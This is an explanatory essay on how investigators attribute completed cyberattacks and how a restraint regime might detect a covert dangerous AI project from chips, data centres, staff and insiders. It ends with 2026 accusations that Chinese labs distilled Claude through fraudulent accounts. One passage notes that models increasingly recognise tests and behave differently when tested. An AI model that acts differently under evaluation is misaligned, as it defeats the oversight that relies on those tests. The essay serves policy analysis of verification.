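# Identifying a dangerous AI project before harm, compared with attributing a completed cyberattack

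## How a completed cyberattack is attributed, and what changes when nothing has happened yet

Attribution means judging who is responsible for an act or a project and stating how confident that judgement is. In computer security, the act is usually an intrusion into a network, and investigators work back from the damage, such as stolen files or wrecked machines, to whoever caused it. Governments and security companies have done this since at least the late 1990s and have become fairly good at it. Proposals to stop states and companies from building artificial intelligence that others judge too dangerous raise a newer problem, because someone has to notice the forbidden project while it is still under way, before it has harmed anybody.

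Investigators of a cyberattack know that someone carried it out, even if they never identify the culprit. A government watching for a dangerous AI project must first establish whether one exists, and most of the difficulty lies there. It can search for years for a secret project that doesn't exist, and may never learn that there was nothing to find. Much of what makes cyber attribution work depends on the attack having already happened, which is easiest to see by following the process from start to finish.

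### From a broken computer to a named state

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Lin describes the process as starting with "errant" behaviour, such as a computer freezing, a missile missing its target or a cash machine pouring hundreds of $20 bills onto the street. If nobody notices any sign of the errant behaviour, nobody investigates. Investigators first have to decide whether there was foul play, since a programming flaw or a careless user can produce the same result. Lin's example is an office worker who finds a spreadsheet missing. Network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted it the evening before, but she denies touching it, and an intruder may have acted through her machine. Attribution starts only if the IT staff conclude that the deletion was malicious.

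*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) proposed the Q Model, an influential map of the questions investigators should ask on three levels. On the tactical level, forensic specialists work out how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other intelligence and the political context to form competing hypotheses about what sort of operation it was. On the strategic level, senior officials judge who is responsible and why, and check the analysts' case for weak assumptions. Rid and Buchanan also count communicating the result to politicians and the public as part of attribution. Work can start on any level, but conclusions become less certain from the tactical level to the strategic. For example, investigators can use log files to establish how malicious code entered a network, but can rarely determine a motive from them.

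Investigators collect many technical traces, including the addresses of the servers that controlled the malicious software, digital fingerprints of its files, and the attackers' habits, such as a certain style of deceptive email followed by a certain way of moving between machines. They also look at working hours and language. When the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, it noted that the group switched its control infrastructure off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, on a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. Careto, an espionage tool, contained an encryption key named after a Spanish expletive. An adversary can fake most of these traces. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, gives the hypothetical example of an operation that runs during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, on a Cyrillic keyboard. Those three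 clues together would not justify accusing the Russian government, because private hackers in Russia, or impostors anywhere, could leave the same traces.

Investigators compare each new incident with past ones, because attack groups reuse tools and servers, which take time and money to set up. Analysts group past incidents that share tools, servers and targets into clusters called intrusion sets or advanced persistent threats. When researchers studied the espionage program Duqu in 2011, they were reasonably certain that the people who wrote it had also written Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because the two shared key modules and the code was not widely available. However, two companies can disagree about which incidents belong to the same campaign, and the internet-governance scholar Mueller points out that the results are not backed by any internationally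 recognised forensic process.

Matching an attack to a known group doesn't settle whom to hold responsible. Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and he illustrates the difference with a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The attack comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, and that someone in Greece has hijacked. The person in Greece is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco site but never talked about hacking. Investigators can identify Karen with forensics and a subpoena, but to identify George they need foreign help or have to do some hacking themselves. They can't determine from log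 files alone whether Russia attacked the United States. *Background Paper No. 18*, from the Washington think tank ORF America, identifies the link between the perpetrators and the government they work for as the main uncertainty in attribution today.

Investigators sometimes close that gap, usually by using more kinds of sources. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online handle "cpyy" through registration data to a man named Chen Ping, and then through Chen's photo albums to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The US investigation known as Moonlight Maze began in 1998, after intruders had raided the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Besides forensic data, the team used intercepts, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, to see whether communications equipment had recently appeared on them. It attributed the intrusions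 to the Russian government with, in Rid and Buchanan's words, "a reasonable level of certainty".

Decision-makers receive the finding with a confidence level attached. In 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. According to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), investigators look at the attacker's techniques, the malicious software, the infrastructure, the likely intent and outside reporting, weigh rival theories, and then choose one of three grades:

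- High confidence: investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party is responsible, and they see no viable alternative.
- Moderate confidence: the evidence is clear and convincing, but alternatives remain possible.
- Low confidence: the evidence points to a particular actor, but there are significant gaps in the information.

Attribution borrows its wording from the courtroom, but what the law requires is a separate question. In practice, analysts attribute attacks when they are well short of certain. Jim Richberg, then ODNI's national intelligence manager for cyber, explained in C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018) that without conclusive forensic evidence, analysts can still point to similar past cases, known motives and a plausible political setting. He said this might support only moderate confidence, but analysts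 still owe policymakers a judgement.

Publishing an attribution is a political choice. A government may stay silent to protect a source or to avoid upsetting other diplomacy. Rid and Buchanan favour more openness, arguing that detail makes an accusation more credible and lets outsiders improve on it. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) argues that public attributions should include enough evidence for others to cross-check them. Exposure can also interrupt the attacker's operations. When the security company Kaspersky Lab published its report on Careto in February 2014, the operators dismantled the operation within an hour. A Chinese army unit that the company Mandiant exposed in 2013 went quiet for 41 days.

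### The Sony Pictures intrusion

In late November 2014 the film studio Sony Pictures Entertainment confirmed that attackers had destroyed systems and stolen large amounts of data. Thousands of its computers stopped working, and it had to take its entire network offline. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility and threatened the studio, its employees and the theatres that showed its films. Sony had called in the FBI within hours. On 19 December, less than four weeks after the attack came to light, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. *FBI Blames North Korea for Sony Hacking* (Levine, 2014) called this a rare official statement.

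The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives the FBI's three grounds for attributing the attack to North Korea. First, the malware that wiped Sony's data resembled programs the bureau knew North Korean actors had developed, with similarities in specific lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods. Second, several internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware. Third, the tools resembled those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media outlets, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea. The bureau said it could not share everything it had because it needed to protect sensitive sources and methods.

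All three grounds are comparisons with earlier activity that the US government believed it had already attributed. They are strong evidence if the earlier attributions were right and nobody else had obtained the tools, but outsiders could check neither condition. Some of the withheld evidence may have been different. Lin notes reports that the finding rested partly on data from monitoring instruments. Governments place such instruments in advance on networks that an adversary might use, so they must first decide that a particular adversary is worth the investment.

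The security company Norse rejected the FBI's conclusion. *FBI blames North Korea for Sony cyber* (2014), a blog post that collected the press coverage, quotes the company's head, Sam Glines, telling CNN on 27 December that North Korea was "unequivocally" not behind the attack. Three days later the Daily Beast reported Norse's theory that disgruntled employees had carried out the attack in stages, beginning as early as July, and that North Korea had merely praised it once it became public. An inside job was a sensible hypothesis to test, since insiders already have access and knowledge that outsiders must acquire. But the government's case got firmer. By September 2018 the Justice Department had named North Korean hackers for the Sony attack, a far more specific claim than blaming a regime, and easier to refute if it is wrong. Secrecy about evidence still made the attribution easier to dispute.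 A former official described to C4ISRNET an international meeting at which a Russian representative told the State Department's top cyber official that North Korea was not responsible, because nobody had provided sufficient evidence.

The FBI and Norse argued heatedly about who had wrecked the computers, but nobody disputed that an attack had happened. One of them could be wrong about the culprit without casting doubt on the attack itself.

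### What a restraint regime has to know

A restraint regime is any arrangement, by treaty or threat, meant to stop actors from building AI that others judge too dangerous. It sets a red line, meaning an activity or capability that triggers a response, and someone then has to find out whether anyone is crossing it.

One form is a verified agreement, in which states promise to stay behind the red line and accept checks, such as declarations and inspections, so that each can see whether the others are keeping the promise. The other form is a threat of sabotage. Its best-known version comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue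 its own. They instead describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it nears completion. Rivals have reason to act because the project could give one state control of a system that could overwhelm the rest, or its makers could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Their responses escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes, and finally threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but others dispute that it would be stable.

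The two forms need different knowledge, at different times:

| | Verified agreement | Threat of sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must find out | Whether declared sites do only what their owners say, and whether undeclared sites exist | Which project is a bid for dominance, where it runs, and what would disable it |
| By when | Early enough for questions, an inspection and a joint response | Before the project nears completion, with time left for the sabotage to work |
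| Who must find the evidence convincing | The other parties, including those friendly to the accused | The state that would act |

In practice the forms overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying alone and don't attack data centres that only serve consumers. This safeguard matters because, in the paper's account, a state should expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and a rival that has misread the evidence can believe this as firmly as one that has read it correctly.

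Lin's three targets of attribution have rough equivalents in a dangerous AI project. The machine corresponds to a data centre, the person at the keyboard to a company or laboratory, and the party ultimately responsible to a government that ordered, funded or tolerated the work. A saboteur could act knowing little more than the data centre's location. A state that wants to accuse another of breaking an agreement needs to link the data centre to the company or laboratory, and that organisation to the government. The link to the government is likely to be the weakest, as it is in cyber cases.

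MAIM would also lead to ordinary cyberattacks, which would need to be attributed too. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A developer whose new model disappoints may not know whether the cause was an attack or bad luck, the same uncertainty as in Lin's example of the missing spreadsheet but with far more at stake.

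### What the investigator loses

A completed attack gives investigators a time, a place and a victim to start from, whereas an AI project under way offers none of these. What counts as a violation depends on where the regime drew the red line, and two governments with identical information could disagree about whether a project has crossed it. An attack also frees up money and people to investigate it. Rid and Buchanan note that the damage, actual or threatened, often determines how much effort goes into an investigation, and that an apparently harmless breach may get none. An ongoing project has done no damage, so somebody must decide in advance whom to watch and how closely, as the Americans apparently did with North Korea.

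Before an AI project has caused harm, there is no victim's network to search. Sony owned the hacked network and gave the FBI access the same day. An AI developer can do its work without touching anyone else's computers, and it keeps the records on its own premises, under its own control. Outsiders can watch from a distance, spy, or ask to be let in. Hendrycks and colleagues assume a good deal of spying, and suggest that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. In the Sony case, the FBI relied most heavily on comparisons with earlier operations by known culprits. Even a successful spy could not make such comparisons, because no government has a file of past prohibited AI projects.

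The list of suspects also changes, because it now includes "nobody". Suppose investigators of an intrusion think there is a 60 per cent chance that state A was responsible, a 25 per cent chance that a group of insiders was, and a 15 per cent chance that it was someone else. If they clear the insiders, A's share rises to 80 per cent. Now suppose a government looking for a secret AI project thinks it 90 per cent likely that there is none. Assuming there is one project at most, it splits the remaining 10 per cent in the same proportions, giving A 6 per cent, B 2.5 and everyone else 1.5. If it clears B, A's share rises only to about 6.2 per cent, while the share for "nobody" rises to just over 92. Eliminating suspects is fairly useful in cyber attribution, but here the government has learned almost nothing about A by clearing B.

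Breaking into a film studio's network is wrong whoever does it, so an investigator who proves that a certain group did it has proved the offence, even if the motive is unknown. Building data centres, buying chips and hiring researchers, by contrast, are ordinary business. A government could establish beyond doubt that a company is training a very large model and still not know whether it has found a violation, because that depends on what the model will be able to do or what someone means to do with it. These questions belong at the top of the Q Model, where Rid and Buchanan find certainty lowest.

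Finally, delay matters more when the harm has not yet happened. Rid and Buchanan warn that attribution is poorer when investigators have less time, and that political events can move faster than the investigation. But a late answer about a completed attack keeps much of its value. The Justice Department named North Korean hackers years after the Sony intrusion, and the accusation still served to punish and perhaps to deter. The value of identifying a dangerous AI project depends on the lead time, which is the interval between a usable warning and the point when stopping the project no longer helps. The evidence will tend to improve as the project grows and its purpose becomes clearer, but the lead time shrinks over the same months, so investigators may reach the right conclusion too late to prevent harm.

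### Volt Typhoon, a case in between

Cyber investigators sometimes start work before any damage is done, so a sceptic could object that the contrast is too sharp. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that analysts may occasionally suspect malicious activity before any technical indicator flags it, or even before it begins. ODNI's (2017) framework for describing cyber threats runs from preparation, through engagement with the target and presence inside its network, to effects. Its examples of preparation include dedicating resources and creating capabilities, which would describe an AI project reasonably well.

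Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft named and exposed in May 2023, is the hardest case to fit into the contrast between a completed attack and one that has not happened yet. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI, together with allied agencies, attributed the group to the Chinese state. They reported that it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Although the group had not destroyed anything, the agencies judged with high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt those services in a future crisis or conflict. China denied the accusation.

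The agencies made this public attribution at their highest level of confidence, although the harm had not happened. They relied partly on reasoning about the group's purpose. Its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, since a water utility holds few secrets that a spy would want. The activity was also hard to tell from legitimate work, because the intruders mostly used administrative tools already on the machines instead of bringing their own malware. The search for a dangerous AI project is similar in both respects.

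But an intrusion had occurred, so someone was responsible. Victims could open their networks to investigators, there were records of unauthorized logins, and analysts could compare the intruders' habits across dozens of sites. The agencies had to forecast only what the intruders meant to do next, and a wrong forecast would not have made it wrong to remove them. Even if they wanted only information, they had no right to be in those networks. With an AI project, the accusation rests entirely on the forecast, so a government that misreads the purpose of a data centre has accused, and under MAIM perhaps sabotaged, someone who was doing nothing forbidden.

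## What an unfinished AI project reveals, and what each trace can prove

Suppose a government announces that a rival is secretly building an AI system able to overpower every other country. It is making four claims at once:

- A project exists.
- A particular government, company or laboratory owns or directs it.
- Its purpose is something the restraint regime prohibits.
- It is close to a dangerous capability.

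People easily mistake evidence of one fact about an AI project for evidence of the others. A satellite photograph of an enormous building with rows of cooling fans on the roof is good evidence of a data centre, and may help identify the owner. But it can't show what the chips are computing or how capable the resulting model will be.

How hard it is to prove a prohibited purpose depends on what the regime bans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with a ban on certain AI research, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. MIRI's draft agreement would require developers to report any training run above 10^22 arithmetic operations, along with its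 code, so an unreported run of that size would be a violation whatever its purpose. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, though MIRI concedes that it has no good working definition of such research yet.

The table shows the most that each kind of evidence can usually support.

| Trace | A project exists | Who directs it | Its purpose is prohibited | It is close to a dangerous capability |
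|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and inventories | Suggestive, if many chips are missing | Buyers, who may be intermediaries | No | Rough limit on its scale |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Only that capacity exists | Often the owner, less often the user | No | Rough limit on its scale |
| Hiring and movement of researchers | Weak | Sometimes the employer | Weak | No |
| Money | Weak | Sometimes the payer | No | No |
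| Intercepted communications | Strong, if genuine | Strong, if genuine | Strong, if genuine | What the developers believe |
| Insiders | Strong, if truthful | As far up as the insider can see | Strong, if truthful | What the developers believe |

### Chips

AI chips are the easiest input to track because so few companies make them. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs the vast majority, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced processors these chips need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a search for one giant building might find nothing.

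Estimates of chip smuggling into China give some idea of how well outsiders can do this. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total.

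Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It started the first estimate with indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or had gone missing. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible (a note to the same report gives 10 to 60). For the second estimate, it took reporters' counts of sellers of banned chips in China and multiplied the number of sellers by what each might sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, although some of the same cases appear in both estimates.

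Prosecutors and investigative journalists have pursued this activity for years, and the high estimate is still more than five times the low one. Individual cases also show how little a missing chip proves. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but Epoch AI's model also allows for none of them being there. C4ADS (2026) found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, so even identifying the buyer doesn't establish who was in charge.

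Smuggled chips may also have nothing to do with a dangerous AI project. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, large enough that Nvidia insisted on visiting the site to check the installation. Companies want these chips for ordinary commercial reasons, and they have a motive to hide them wherever buying them is restricted. A state that finds a hidden stockpile therefore has evidence that someone wanted to hide the chips, but not that they were meant for a dangerous project.

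Fewer chips should escape under an agreement with inspectors and chip registers, but how many fewer is largely guesswork. In a post defending MIRI's draft agreement, an author there writes "Nobody knows" and guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Owners might hide chips before the agreement starts, or buy gaming processors and modify them, though the author thinks the second method would be easy to detect. The author also expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out. The post gives no calculation for the range, and the uncertainty about past smuggling into China alone is more than twice as wide.

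The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to model the problem for *Plan A*, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. It assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China is competent at hiding them and the United States at looking for them. With 80 per cent confidence, it estimated that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million of them.

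According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the forecasters expect about 98.5 per cent of existing chips to be found, because most are in giant data centres and investigators can trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. A government could have plenty of evidence about the remaining chips, including missing shipments and evasive customers, that is too ambiguous to show whether there was a violation. The forecasts estimate how much a cheat could hide, and a government would be making a serious mistake if it treated them as evidence that someone had cheated.

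### Buildings, power and cooling

Large numbers of chips need a building, a great deal of electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find such sites using news reports, planning permits and commercial satellite images. They look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

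To estimate a site's computing capacity, the analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each, then work out how much heat the equipment could remove. That gives them the power available to the computers. To get the number of chips, they divide this by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment needs. Often they don't know the type of chip, so they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

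Manufacturers' specifications suggest that estimates of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI's estimates have been more accurate than that. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference figure. Epoch AI had adjusted its model using that reference data, so these results somewhat overstate its accuracy. Outsiders can also use such estimates to correct an owner's claims. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that when Musk announced the site had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's imagery suggested it had cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

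Bigger mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79. The group concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, where local governments publish permits, so the missing capacity is not necessarily hidden. An intelligence agency could find more because it has better satellites and can intercept messages. But hardly anyone in the database is trying to stay out of it, whereas a state with a secret project would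 not publish its building permits.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity would not show who is using it or for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry puts a Nebraska data centre at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts, but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". This is a relatively easy case because Google owns the chips. Elsewhere, AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers under secret arrangements, and several tenants may share a site.

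The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with an old one or test a research idea, and all three uses consume electricity and give off heat. Cooling equipment shows only how hard the chips could work without overheating, not how hard they are working. Inspectors with instruments inside the building could learn more, since training and answering questions tend to place different demands on power and memory. But Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to tell the two apart by power consumption if a capable state were trying to disguise them.

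Secret projects also become harder to detect as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher points out that such a project could use its chips to run existing models that design experiments and write the code for them. Technically this is the same activity as serving a chatbot to the public, so inspectors would have to read the models' output to recognise the violation.

### Projects too small to see

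Some prohibited work might need very little hardware. Scher cites his colleague Barnett's 2025 analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10^21 operations in all. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

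At the Omaha site's ratio of power to capacity, eight H100-equivalents would draw about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. In one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, 10,000 H100s were originally priced at $250 million, so eight would cost around $200,000. Neither the electricity bill nor the purchase would interest an intelligence agency. At the same ratio, the lower end of the MIRI guess, 10,000 H100-equivalents, would draw about 12 megawatts. The upper end, 500,000, would draw about 600 megawatts, but the owner could divide it among six or seven sites below 100 megawatts, a range in which Epoch AI thinks its search misses many sites.

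However, an innovation is far from a finished system. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and that several of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at that scale. To surpass the best existing models, a project would have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to notice. Nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips would hold back frontier research. If the effect would be severe, outsiders could concentrate on large sites and accept that they will miss small ones, but they would be watching the wrong sites if clever ideas could largely make up for hardware.

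One of Scher's proposals relies on this need to scale up. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published or declared. A secret project might develop its ideas on a few hidden chips, then use a large monitored cluster for the final training run. An unfamiliar algorithm in the code would then be evidence that someone had been doing research elsewhere, even if the inspectors didn't know where. This check would miss a project that trained only on its own hidden chips.

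### Researchers and money

Scher lists eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects, most of which rely on people. The eight are whistleblowing, intelligence work against known suspects, a wider search for unknown ones, interviews with researchers and officials, search warrants and inspections, public insistence by leaders that secret projects are a serious offence, lie detection, and sting operations. In a sting, an agent might pose as a recruiter for a secret laboratory to see who accepts, or as a customer looking for unregistered chips.

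Watching AI researchers is feasible if only a few of them are important to progress. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and a common view is that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. One guess is that progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on it. If forty of those researchers left their jobs and moved to the same small town, a foreign government would have good reason to find out why.

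When specialists change jobs, their destination might reveal who employs them, and their specialities might suggest what they are working on. But prohibited research requires mostly the same skills as permitted research. An agreement would also force many specialists to change jobs by making their old work illegal, and the suspicious moves would be hard to find among thousands of innocent ones. This trace may eventually disappear, because Scher expects the work to shift substantially from people to AI systems within several years. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but could manage without famous scientists.

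Financial records have similar limits. They are most useful for linking a project to its owner. Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. Financial intelligence can sometimes identify who is paying, even when a project rents its chips or hires staff through another company, but a chain of shell companies can hide the owner. In the largest American smuggling case so far, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment through a company that had no capacity to store or use so many machines. That lack of capacity helped to expose the scheme, but an invoice for servers doesn't show whether the customer will use them to train a forbidden model or to recommend videos.

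### Intercepts and insiders

Outsiders usually have to find out what a project's members say to one another to learn its purpose. Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so even secret work tends to leave written records. An agency that obtained a project's research plans and its correspondence with a ministry could establish that the project existed, who ordered it and what they wanted from it.

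*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence among six approaches that could each help to check every part of an agreement on large-scale AI. A state can also gather intelligence alone. But the paper warns that third parties would find the results hard to verify. The FBI had the same problem when it attributed the Sony attack. Even genuine documents can mislead. A laboratory director who tells a minister that superintelligence will arrive by spring may be reporting a result or asking for a bigger budget.

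Insiders can put such documents in context, and whistleblowers come first in Scher's list of mechanisms. The best evidence on what they might contribute is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, across 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. They filled in 58 fields about each case from interviews and press reports, spending 90 to 180 minutes on most cases.

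At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers also knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which is far more than a satellite could reveal. Some people came forward despite working in secrecy. A fifth of the cases came from the intelligence sector, including three that concerned the US National Security Agency. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it.

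The first report often failed. Half of first reports went to someone inside the organisation, whereas more than 80 per cent of last reports went outside it. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing had lasted a median of three years. A secret AI project might finish sooner. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Since 73 per cent of the cases occurred in the United States, somebody who exposed a state's secret programme in a country with fewer protections could expect worse. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, as well as rewards.

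Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only whistleblowers who succeeded. Their sample includes nobody who knew of wrongdoing and kept quiet, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a secret project is to produce a whistleblower, and a government can't infer much from the absence of one. The sample also includes no false tips. A disgruntled engineer might invent a violation, or an honest one might mistake permitted work for forbidden work, and 30 cases of real wrongdoing can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The organisations were also large, with an estimated median of about 38,000 employees. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, and a covert laboratory would try to keep the number small.

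### Why the developer may not know how close it is

Even a truthful insider with full access could be wrong about how close the project is to a dangerous capability. Developers choose a model's size, training data and training method, but Scher writes that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting what abilities will result. Developers find out mostly by training the model and testing it.

The tests can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failed test doesn't prove that it is unable to, because somebody might still get it to succeed with better instructions, extra training or additional tools. Scher therefore considers it infeasible at present to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so they may behave differently when tested than when in use. And an outside body can test only the models it knows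 about and has access to.

An agreement can partly avoid this difficulty by prohibiting something measurable, such as a training run above a certain size. But Baker and colleagues caution that someone still has to show that the limit corresponds to the danger. A project with improved methods could produce something alarming while staying below the limit, or a project could exceed the limit and produce a mediocre model.

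Outsiders are worse placed than the developer because they have to guess how many chips a hidden project has, how good its algorithms are and how long it has been running. Some critics of MIRI's draft agreement suggested that the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they expect a secret one to have, to see how far it gets. The MIRI author has mixed feelings about this, since the authorities would be developing what they had forbidden. The exercise would also show only what a project of the assumed size could do. Yet the authorities need to know how far the hidden project could have got to estimate the lead time and decide how urgently to act.

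### The distillation accusations of 2026

American AI companies spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling other companies' models on an enormous scale, while the distillation was still going on. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often use this standard technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told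 US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.

Like Sony, Anthropic had evidence on its own computers. Its logs showed groups of accounts with identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Many individual requests looked harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on the same request, all aimed at one narrow skill, did not look like ordinary use. In some requests, users asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful for training another model.

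Anthropic compared internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and the servers they came through to identify who was behind the accounts, and in some cases consulted other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is close to ordinary cyber attribution, and Anthropic expressed high confidence in the result. Resellers made attribution harder. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those from unrelated customers. Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

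Anthropic came closest to catching an unfinished project in the MiniMax case. It detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, an outsider learned from its own logs that a rival was training a model, roughly when, and which skills the rival wanted the model to have.

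On 23 April the White House took up the accusation in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote of "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he attributed this claim to information that the US government held. He described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricks to make models reveal proprietary information, and promised that the government would share intelligence with American companies and look for ways to punish offenders. The memo mainly added official backing, which gives the accusation more weight but doesn't allow anyone else to check it.

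The claim about who was responsible then grew broader in the retelling. Anthropic's evidence pointed to laboratories based in China and their staff, but the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that the country itself was running the campaigns. Evidence that a laboratory's employees sent the requests doesn't show that the Chinese government asked them to.

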